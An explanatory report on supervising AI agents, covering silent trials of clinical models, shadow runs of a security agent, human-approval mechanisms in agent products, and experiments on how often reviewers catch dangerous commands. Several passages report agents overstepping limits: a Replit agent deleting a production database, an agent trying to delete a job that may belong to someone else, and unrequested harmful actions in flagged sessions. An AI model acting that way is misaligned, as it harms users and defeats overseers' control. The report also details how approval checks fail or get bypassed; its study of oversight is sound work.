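A silent trial in Toronto revealed a failure that tests on old data had missed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports on a model the team had built to predict, from ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys, which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On images held back from the original data, the model's AUC was 0.90.

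From August to December 2020, the team ran it on new patients while the clinicians treated them without seeing the predictions. On these 523 kidneys, the AUC fell to 0.50, and the model classified every kidney as obstructed. If clinicians had relied on it, they might have sent healthy infants for invasive tests.

The researchers first suspected that differences in the patients were the cause, since the new patients were younger than those in the original data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting the new images to JPEG before the model processed them brought the AUC to about 0.85. Because the team had found this fix by experimenting on the trial's data, they retrained the model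 and tested it on a second group of new patients, where it scored 0.91.

The trial had a limitation common to many shadow runs. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery to relieve the obstruction, so the model's score partly measured agreement with the surgeons. If the surgeons operated on a child who would have recovered anyway, the model got credit for predicting the surgery.

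Penda Health instead used shadow operation to create a comparison group. In 2025 it gave a new version of AI Consult to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random. The tool checked each of their visits in the background and showed a red alert for serious problems. For the other clinicians it ran silently, logging the alerts it would have shown. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits across 15 clinics.

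At first, showing the alerts made little difference. In both groups, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending this way fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the silent group. Independent doctors who didn't know which group a visit came from found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with visible alerts. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

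The silent group showed how often the tool would raise alerts, but it couldn't show that clinicians would initially ignore many of them. Penda also had to watch clinicians at work to discover that responses often arrived too late to be useful.

Fewer errors in clinical records also don't guarantee healthier patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a randomised trial of the tool with 103 clinicians and more than 9,000 patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Clinicians who used the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the others, with no significant effect after adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics. Poursoltan and colleagues conclude that silent deployment can establish whether a tool performs well locally, but not whether using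 it improves outcomes.

### A security-alert agent in shadow for two weeks

Suppose the company runs its security agent in shadow for two weeks, during which 2,000 alerts arrive. For each alert the agent decides whether to close it as harmless or escalate it, and for escalated alerts it also chooses a response, such as disabling an account or cutting a laptop off from the network. The analysts work through the same alerts without seeing its decisions. The invented results are as follows:

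| | Analysts escalated | Analysts closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent escalated** | 50 | 40 |
| **Agent closed** | 10 | 1,900 |

The agent flagged 50 of the 60 alerts that the analysts escalated and 40 that they didn't. These counts are more informative than its overall agreement rate of 97.5% (1,950 alerts). Because most alerts are harmless, an agent that closed every alert unread would have agreed with the analysts on 97% (1,940 alerts).

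The 40 extra alerts may be false alarms or attacks that the analysts missed, so a senior analyst has to investigate them, along with the 10 that only the analysts escalated. If the company assumed its analysts were always right, it would count any attack that only the agent caught as a false alarm. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI models extracted hospital quality measures from records, and human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between the models and the staff.

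The 1,900 alerts that both sides closed are harder to judge, since an attack that both missed would look like agreement. The company can investigate a random sample, but a small sample may contain no attacks. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues faced a similar problem in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), when they ran an AI system in shadow on 13,802 chest X-rays in Greater Manchester. They directly measured the share of X-rays each setting would move up the queue, which ranged from 11% to 38%. They didn't check which patients had cancer, and assumed that 1% did. Their figure for how reliably the system cleared healthy patients depends on that assumption and on a separate set of confirmed cancers.

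The logs can also show how long the agent took, what its queries cost and whether it opened records it didn't need. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for smaller companies, adds that shadow operation exposes missing data, fragile connections between systems and corrections that employees make but don't record. For example, analysts may know that the laptop list is out of date and correct for it from memory, while the agent treats the list as accurate.

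The company can't score the effects of the agent's actions, because the agent's decisions were never carried out. Suppose the agent decides at 9:00 to disable an account, and an analyst disables it at 10:00 after phoning the employee. During that hour, the intruder opens a shared folder and triggers three more alerts. The agent may handle all three correctly, but they might never have occurred if its first decision had taken effect. The intruder might also have switched to a second stolen account, triggering alerts that aren't in the log. If the login was legitimate, the agent would have locked an employee out of work for a morning, and the log wouldn't show that either.

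Other records can fill part of this gap. *AI as an intervention* pairs silent trials with off-policy evaluation, which uses records of past decisions to estimate what would have happened under different ones. This works only if people sometimes made the choice the agent now proposes. If the analysts have never cut off a payment server during working hours, their records can't show what would happen if the agent did.

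The run also doesn't test the agent's ability to act. The agent had no permission to disable accounts, so nobody knows whether its commands would have worked or affected the right account. The company can test the commands on a copy of its systems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to systems that learn by trial and error, puts simulator tests first, then shadow operation, then a small, guarded live release. How long to observe the agent and how much evidence justifies giving it more freedom are part of the decision to promote it.

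### The cost of staying at this level

During the agent's two weeks in shadow mode, the analysts still handle all 2,000 alerts themselves, and someone also reviews the cases where they and the agent disagreed. If the agent correctly identifies an attack at 3:00 a.m., its decision sits in a log until people arrive for work. The company can reduce this risk by having the software wake an analyst when the agent judges a case to be an emergency. The analyst then knows the agent's judgment, so the company should leave those cases out when it compares the agent's decisions with the analysts'.

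In medicine, withholding useful warnings is also an ethical problem. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, notes that silent deployment complicates informed consent, because a trial may put patients in a group where nobody sees output that staff could have acted on. How much patients lose is uncertain. Korom and colleagues estimated that AI Consult would prevent about 22,000 diagnostic errors a year across Penda's clinics, a benefit patients would not get if it ran silently, but the later randomised trial found no clear effect on treatment failure.

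How much is lost by keeping an agent observe-only depends on its job. An agent that monitors compliance and writes a monthly report loses little, because the report is all anyone wants from it. Poursoltan and colleagues stress that more automation isn't always the better end point. If a refund agent can never issue payments, the clerk still has to make every one. Observe-only operation is a cautious default for such an agent until someone has assessed it, but even a long shadow run won't show how well the clerk would catch its mistakes, because the clerk never sees its proposals.

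## How human approval before action works

At the human-approval level, the clerk sees the agent's proposals, and no refund goes out until the clerk approves it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives that companies also use. A person can review what the agent has done before the work continues, or the agent can run alone until something signals risk, such as an irreversible operation, and then ask. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in production use and found approval beforehand in 15. A failure at any of the several steps between the proposal and the payment can release a refund that nobody approved.

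### One refund from proposal to record

Suppose a customer reports that a €180 lamp arrived broken. The agent reads the order, checks the delivery record and produces a tool call to refund €180 to the card used for the purchase.

The software around the agent must catch this call before it reaches the payment system. LangChain's *Human in the loop*, a guide to a toolkit for building agents, describes a component that compares each proposed call with a list of tools that need review. If the refund tool is on the list, the component pauses the agent and saves its state so it can resume from the same point. The pause doesn't help if the agent can reach the payment system another way, such as through a general tool for running commands. It also covers only the actions that someone put on the list. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses and repairs faults in cloud systems, shows Approve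 and Deny buttons only for changes to Azure infrastructure. Microsoft's *Run modes* warns that the agent sends emails and posts to Teams without this approval step unless the customer adds separate controls. In a shop with the same gap, the agent could email a customer to promise a refund before the clerk had approved the payment.

The clerk then needs to see what the action will do and what it will affect. Microsoft's sample request includes the service the agent would restart, the reason, and a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. Wang and colleagues found that many products show much less. Some show only a prompt to allow the action, and others show the raw command, which a reviewer without technical training can't judge.

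A summary that doesn't match the call is worse than no summary. If the agent writes the text on the screen, the clerk may read "refund €180 for the lamp" and approve a call that refunds €1,800 or credits another customer's card. The software should take the amount and the recipient from the call itself and show the agent's explanation separately. Even product documentation can contain a misleading summary. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a guide to agents that work with factory data, includes a sample request that begins "I adjusted the threshold" and asks whether this was appropriate. The platform actually holds the change until someone replies or the time runs out, so a reviewer could wrongly think it was too late to prevent it.

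The request must also reach someone with the authority to decide. Microsoft says only designated administrators can approve the Azure agent's actions. If the shop accepts approval from anyone who is logged in, a temporary worker could release a payment they aren't allowed to make directly. The software has to identify the approver through the login system, not from what a user tells the agent.

LangChain's component lets the reviewer approve the call, edit it or reject it with feedback. The clerk might cut the refund to €90 because only the shade broke. LangChain recommends small edits, since a large one can lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool several times. A fourth option, "respond", is for answering the agent's questions. If the clerk used it to refuse a payment, the model would treat the reply as a successful result and could tell the customer that the money is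 on its way.

LangChain's component can also ignore a refusal, because it checks again whether the call needs approval when the agent resumes. Suppose the shop requires approval only outside office hours, the agent pauses at 8:55, and the clerk refuses the refund at 9:05. The rule no longer applies, so the refund goes through despite the refusal. LangChain therefore tells developers to write rules that always give the same result for the same call.

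If nobody replies, LangChain leaves the request pending. HiveMQ lets the customer choose whether an unanswered action runs, waits for a later cycle or is cancelled. By default, it runs the action after five minutes, so anyone who objects must veto it before then. Cancelling is usually safer, but in one of HiveMQ's examples, an agent asks to stop a production line that has failed its quality checks. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the platform cancels the stop and the line keeps running. Emergency actions like this one need a person on call, whichever setting the company picks.

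After the clerk approves, the software must run exactly the call the clerk saw. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, saves the tool's name, parameters and the rest of the request when the agent pauses, and resumes from that copy. If the agent rewrote the call after approval, the amount or the recipient could change.

An agent can make the call that a human approved and still produce the wrong result. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with approval to change invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database makes the change, but an automatic rule also adds a notification that nobody approved. In another version, the agent sends a payment request and the bank's reply gets lost, so the agent may pay twice if it tries again.

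The EffectMatch system makes each approval valid for one attempt and counts it as used before the action starts, so a crash can't make it available again. It then holds the database changes in a provisional state, compares them with the list of approved changes, and makes them permanent only if the two match exactly. In a test on twelve business tasks, the researchers wrote down the correct outcome of each task beforehand and then introduced faults. EffectMatch accepted every run without a fault and rejected the wrong outcome in all 39 combinations of task and fault, each repeated three times. It can't hold back a payment that has already been sent to an outside bank, and can then only stop the agent from continuing as if the payment had succeeded.

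Finally, the software should record the call, the approver, the decision and the result. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes such logs for Codex, its coding agent. When a security alert reports that Codex did something unusual, OpenAI uses the logs to find out what the user asked for and which actions were approved. An auditor should also be able to tell from the log whether a person refused a request or nobody answered it. For actions that need a documented human decision, HiveMQ advises customers to have unanswered requests rejected, so that the log contains a refusal, even though no person made that decision.

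### Approving an action, a plan or a class of actions

Approving one action at a time, as the clerk in the example does, gives the most precise control but creates the most approval requests. Wang and colleagues point out that a single coding task, such as reorganising a program's login system, can produce dozens of them.

Approving a whole plan takes one decision. Suppose a depot fire destroys fourteen parcels, and the agent proposes to refund and write to all fourteen customers. The clerk can judge the plan as a whole and notice that the customers might prefer replacements. But the clerk approves it before the agent has looked closely at every order. If the agent later finds that one customer has already received a voucher, the plan no longer fits that order. The software therefore has to compare each later call with the plan and request approval again if the agent departs from it.

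People seem to treat plans differently from individual requests. Users of the coding agent Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. But plans also give users more to disagree with, and rejecting one is a convenient way to steer the work, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that reviewing plans catches more dangerous actions.

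A person can also approve a class of actions in advance, usually by clicking "always allow". When Claude Code asks to run a program's tests with the command "npm test", one option is to stop asking about any command that begins with those words. Approving one harmless command this way can therefore also permit later commands that nobody has seen. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves this permission and applies it to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. Approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

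How much a standing permission allows depends on its wording. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet, this rule removes most of the protection approval was meant to give. Wang and colleagues add that these permissions tend to accumulate, and that none of the 21 systems had a principled way to narrow them.

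Approving a class of actions gives the agent bounded autonomy over them, so the approval needs to set the limits that level requires. For example, the permission could be "refunds of up to €50 on domestic orders until the end of the month" instead of "always allow refunds". A person should also approve the class explicitly, because approval of one action doesn't imply approval of similar ones later. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's automated check sometimes wrongly treated approval of an earlier, similar action as consent to a new one.

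### When an approval goes stale

An approval can become wrong before the action runs. In another version of the invoice example from Zhang and colleagues, the company blocklists the supplier after the clerk has approved the payment. The amount and recipient haven't changed, but the clerk would no longer approve the payment.

Shajari proposes to catch such cases by giving each state of an agent's authority a version number. Suppose a trading agent's order receives authorisation under version 41 and joins a queue. While it waits, the market becomes more volatile than it was when the firm tested the agent, so the firm's software lowers the agent's trading limit and the version number rises to 42. The program that submits orders to the broker compares the two numbers and must refuse the order. If the firm still wants to make the trade, the order must go through full authorisation again under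 version 42.

Nobody edited a policy or a permission in this example, so a system that withdrew approvals only after such an edit would have sent the order. The comparison also has to happen at the last point before the broker receives the order, because an earlier check can't detect a later change.

The version number goes up whenever the agent's authority changes, so even raising the trading limit invalidates every order in the queue. This creates extra work for reviewers, but the firm doesn't have to work out which approvals a change affects. Shajari adds an optional second version number for changes that affect a single order but not the agent's overall authority, such as a withdrawn approval. Shajari tested the refusal of outdated orders in one trading prototype with a simulated broker. Refusal works only if the software detects the change in authority or approval.

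A simpler method is to cancel an approval when the thing approved changes. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an option that does this for code. GitHub stores the exact changes a reviewer approved and dismisses the approval if someone alters them before they become part of the main program. A shop could likewise cancel approval of a refund if the amount, the card or the order record changes. It could also make every approval expire after an hour, to limit the harm from changes its software doesn't track.

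### What products do when nobody has chosen

When human approval is the default level, a consequential action waits for a person unless someone at the shop has chosen to let it run without approval. Products differ widely in what they do when nobody has made that choice.

| Product | What happens when nobody has chosen |
|---|---|
| HiveMQ's agents | Every action runs at once, without approval |
| Azure SRE Agent (Microsoft) | Infrastructure changes wait for approval, except in incident response plans and scheduled tasks, where they run alone |
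| Codex (OpenAI) | Work inside a restricted workspace runs; anything that goes beyond it waits for the user |
| LangChain's approval component | Only the tools on the developer's review list wait |
| Strands Agents' approval component | Every tool waits unless the developer has allowed or trusted it |

A voucher tool that the shop forgot to classify would wait for a clerk under Strands Agents' component but run freely under LangChain's.

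HiveMQ recommends explicit approval for high-impact actions such as deleting records, and tells customers never to relax this for actions in its "critical" tier. Yet by default, a new agent runs all of these actions immediately unless the customer changes the settings. Microsoft recommends review for incidents in production systems, but a new incident response plan in its Azure agent starts in autonomous mode unless someone changes it. A company that sees "Review" in the agent's general settings may wrongly assume that it covers everything.

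By default, OpenAI's Codex needs approval to cross a boundary rather than to take actions on a list. It works freely in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks internet access, and it asks the user when it needs to go outside the sandbox. The user sees far fewer requests as a result, but the protection depends on setting the sandbox's limits correctly.

### The case for approval by default

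The main argument for requiring approval by default is that nobody can list every action an agent might take. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database during a development task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to settings that gave the agent write access to production systems. If approval had been the default, the command would have waited until someone reviewed it, even though nobody had foreseen it. Wang and colleagues also report that every public incident in their collection involved a product that allowed actions by default. But they didn't count how many agents ran under each default, so the collection can't show how much safer approval is.

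The person may also know something that the agent doesn't. In one incident in Anthropic's internal log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the company's computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though the job could have been someone else's. An approval request that showed the job's name would have given the user a chance to spot the error.

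Approval also makes it clearer who is responsible. Shajari observes that employees avoid improper actions partly because they have professional duties and could lose their jobs or face legal action, none of which restrains an agent. Requiring a named approver adds someone with those incentives to the decision. This works only if the approver has accurate information, enough time and real power to refuse. For example, a clerk who approves €1,800 because the screen shows €180 is only nominally responsible.

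Wang and colleagues take the popularity of human controls as further evidence, because so many companies adopted them independently. This evidence is weaker, because an approval button is easy to build and lets a company blame the user for a bad outcome. Since their survey, Anthropic has also made an automated check the default for most Claude Code plans.

### Delay, workload and the pressure to switch approval off

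If a company runs 20 agents that each make 30 approval requests an hour, its reviewers receive 600 requests an hour. At 20 seconds each, these take about 3.3 reviewer-hours for every hour the agents run, so the company needs at least four people who do little else. If the agents run day and night, the total is 80 reviewer-hours a day, or ten eight-hour shifts without breaks.

This estimate depends heavily on the time per request. Twenty seconds is enough to read a short summary but not to open the original delivery record. If a proper check takes two minutes, the load rises to 20 reviewer-hours per hour, or one full-time reviewer for each agent.

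Reducing the number of approval requests would help more than reviewing them faster. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that letting Claude Code work freely in a sandbox cut its requests by 84%. The same reduction would leave the 20 agents with 96 requests an hour, which would take about half an hour to review. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use of Codex, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person, and reviewing them all at 20 seconds each would have taken four hours.

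These totals leave out the time agents spend waiting. An agent that works overnight may stop at its first request and make no progress until morning. In the *Agent-First Tool API* design, the agent can do other tasks in the meantime, but that doesn't help if the rest of the work depends on the answer. HiveMQ warns that if an agent runs at regular intervals and a request stays open for longer than the interval, requests from several runs pile up.

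People who tire of approval prompts find ways around them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Most of these rules were very broad: 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed languages such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off. Trębacz and colleagues saw the same behaviour in Codex users, some of whom moved to a mode with no enforced limits. A strict default can therefore protect an organisation less than a moderate one that people keep.

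Both companies published these findings while promoting an automated replacement for human approval. Both were also describing programmers, who can often change their own settings, whereas a refund clerk usually can't. An organisation can also lock the approval setting for everyone, as Claude Code lets administrators do. This keeps approval switched on but doesn't reduce the delay or the workload, and reviewers can still approve requests without reading them.

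Stopping unforeseen actions is most justified when a type of action first appears. After the clerk has handled a few of the new vouchers, the shop knows enough to decide whether they should keep waiting for approval, go through without approval within a limit, or be blocked. If nobody decides, the clerk has to keep reviewing vouchers that are now routine, under a default intended for surprises.

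## What human reviewers catch and miss

When an AI agent proposes refunds, human approval protects the shop only if the clerk rejects the ones that shouldn't go out. In experiments from 2026, reviewers stopped from about one in seven bad actions to about three in four. They did worst when a single bad action appeared among many routine ones, as is usually the case in approval work outside the laboratory.

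### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026, when it made an automated check the default on most Claude Code plans. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment with the coding agent, which asked for their permission as it went along. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

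The testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check, a separate model that allows or blocks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions.

Anthropic also counted 800 commands that the check blocked but a tester approved, and 6 that the check allowed but testers refused. The other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

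| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Check blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Check allowed** | 6 | 110 |

Both safeguards together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Reviewers working like these testers would therefore add almost nothing to such a check. A reviewer who saw only a few doubtful requests a day might add more, but the study didn't test that.

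The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a bad approval had no consequences for them, and a developer with real files at risk might check more carefully. But people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual.

Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean either that one tester in seven read every request carefully or that all of them read roughly one request in seven. A company could deal with a few careless people by choosing its reviewers better, but if everyone has lapses, the remedy is fewer requests. The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

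The 89% is a good result only if the check also lets most safe commands through, because a check that blocked every command would score 100%.

### What approval rates can show

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article about the automated check, gives an earlier figure of 93%. Approval rates are a poor measure of review quality, although commentators often treat them as proof that nobody reads the requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. To tell the two apart, an organisation has to find out how many dangerous requests each one refuses. It can plant harmless test requests, as the experimenters did, or trace incidents back to the person who approved the requests that caused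 them.

Other data fit the idea that users refuse 39% of plans partly because plans give them more to disagree with. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Similarly, a clerk would probably have views on whether a customer deserves a refund but none on how the agent should query the order database.

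*Waypoint* (2026) cites a deployment of HULA, a coding system that needs an engineer to approve its plan before it writes any code. Engineers approved 82% of the plans. The paper also cites research in which reading a plausible plan beforehand increased people's misplaced trust in the agent.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ran from 0, for a reversible change to a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, with 7 meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the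 manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the automated check. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they may not show which mode causes more harm. In a made-up example, each mode handles the same amount of work and produces 63 seriously harmful sessions. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the harm was equal. Automated sessions could be flagged more often if, for example, actions that the check had already blocked still triggered flags.

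Users also chose their own mode. People who work on production systems may have kept manual approval because their work was risky, and they would then have had more opportunities for serious harm. Many users have also written standing permissions that let some commands run without a person seeing them. Claude Code suspends the broadest of these rules when the automated check is on but applies them in manual mode, so some of the harm in the manual sessions may come from commands that nobody reviewed. The comparison is much better evidence of how manual approval works as programmers use it than of what an attentive reviewer would catch.

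### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Users who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's habits in Claude Code change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

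Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step, which leaves little reason to interrupt, to letting the agent run and intervening when something goes wrong. Other explanations are possible, and Anthropic raises some of them itself. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more steering, and manual approval was the product's default at the time, so new users started with it regardless of preference. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

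Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's classification, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, 17% were reactions to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone. A rising interruption rate shows that people are paying attention to the work, but they might still miss a dangerous command.

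Among the agents that Anthropic's customers build on its models, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, rather than require a person to approve every action, which adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The data show that experienced programmers prefer monitoring and intervening to approving each action, but not that this prevents more harm. Programmers can also run tests and restore an earlier version of their code, while a clerk who interrupts the refund agent after it has emailed a customer is too late to stop the email. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared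 irreversible, whereas a refund agent's main job is to send money and messages.

### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists studied these habits long before AI agents existed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's recommendation instead of looking for other evidence, as when a clerk approves a refund the agent recommended although the delivery record on the same screen contradicts it. Complacency is the tendency to check a system less because it has worked well so far. After seeing 300 correct refunds, for example, a clerk may no longer open the delivery record. Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests, but automation bias and complacency can both occur even in a shop with ten refunds a day.

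In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both effects to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks shift attention away from the one that seems to need it least, and a task handled by a reliable machine seems to need the least. They found the effects in experts as well as beginners, and practice did not remove them. This explanation fits a programmer or clerk who answers an agent's requests during other work.

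In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of earlier experiments on how much of a task to automate. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed. This was most likely when the system chose the action as well as analysing information. An agent that asks for approval has always passed that point, because it has already chosen the refund and asks the clerk only to approve or reject it. By this reasoning, a clerk should be better able to notice a mistake if the agent lays out the delivery record and lets the clerk choose the remedy, though each case would take more work.

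Many policies on government algorithms require a person to oversee the algorithm. In a 2022 study of these policies, Ben Green argued that people often can't do the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the requirement can make a flawed tool look acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes onto the person overseeing it. A shop could similarly use a clerk's approval of every payment to justify releasing a poorly tested refund agent.

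Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this research to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. A clerk who hasn't decided a case in a year may no longer know what a suspicious claim looks like. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make this worse because they produce long records faster than anyone can read them. Their position paper gathers other people's evidence, and much of the evidence on lost skills comes from uses of AI other than agents, such as essay writing.

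The older findings apply only partly to approval requests, because much of that research concerned pilots and control-room operators, who had to notice for themselves when something on a display needed attention. An approval request stops the agent and alerts the reviewer. But the reviewer still has to work out which requests deserve a closer look, since a request to refund a broken lamp looks the same whether or not the claim is honest.

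### Silent mistakes and misplaced confidence

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well programmers notice such cases. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent for six tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote one correct program, one with an error that made the supplied tests fail, and one that passed the tests despite a silent defect. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

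Participants readily noticed errors that made a test fail, but in the first round they resolved only 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%). After seeing how their programs had really performed, they resolved 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second round. The feedback may have helped, though they also had more practice by then. Their confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

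A visible failure made people more careful only very briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a failed test, and 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The last figure comes from only six people, so its exact size means little, but it matches the older account of complacency.

Skill at the task mattered more than familiarity with agents. The seven advanced Python programmers resolved 57.1% of the silent defects and the six beginners resolved 16.7%, while people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. The skill groups were also small, but the results still give a shop more reason to have refunds approved by a clerk who knows refunds than by one who knows the software.

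Professional expertise doesn't guarantee good review either, as the Penda Health clinicians showed when they followed much of AI Consult's potentially harmful advice.

### Where reviewers did better

People catch much more when judging actions is their whole task than when, like Anthropic's testers, they have come to write code. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on an online game in which players decide whether to approve an agent's commands. Over 40,000 plays, they caught about two thirds of the threats. The developer who ran the game concedes that players couldn't judge some commands without knowing how the user's computer was set up.

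Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people with no software background reviewed an assistant's actions fairly well. Participants supervised the assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including emails, a trip to the airport and some purchases. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it, and the other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who approved every action separately blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

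This study was easier for participants than the Claude Code study. More than a third of the requests were for actions the user hadn't asked for, so participants soon learned that refusing was sometimes right. Each request described the action in plain language, with the amount or recipient where there was one. The session took about 11 minutes. The measure is also less precise, because an unrequested action isn't always unwelcome. In this group, 79% refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but only 12% refused to let it call the airport to confirm the flight. Someone who allowed the call may have read the request carefully and liked the idea.

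The rarity of bad actions is probably the hardest of these conditions to change. A shop can write its requests in plain language and keep its clerks' shifts short. But if the agent works well, almost every refund it proposes will be correct, and the clerk will get little practice at spotting wrong ones.

### Requests that are easier to judge

The best-supported improvement is to show the reviewer more of what the action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of an approval request on 80 volunteers. In one scenario, a user wants the company's auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the agent had filled the file with raw invoice data several steps earlier.

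Each volunteer used one version and judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original rules and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
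| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last version added no new facts, only a statement above the buttons saying that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, this statement lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so its benefit is plausible but unproven. It made no difference where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the two fullest versions.

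A live system would also have to work out the consequence itself. In a separate test, the software that Hossain and colleagues built to do this detected 89.2% of the violations. A reviewer who has come to rely on the statement might approve the violations it missed because no warning appeared.

Better requests take longer to read. For the 20 agents in the earlier example, reviewers would spend a total of 5.5 hours on the last version for every hour the agents run, compared with 2.7 hours on the short description. With the sandbox in place, the last version would take only 53 minutes.

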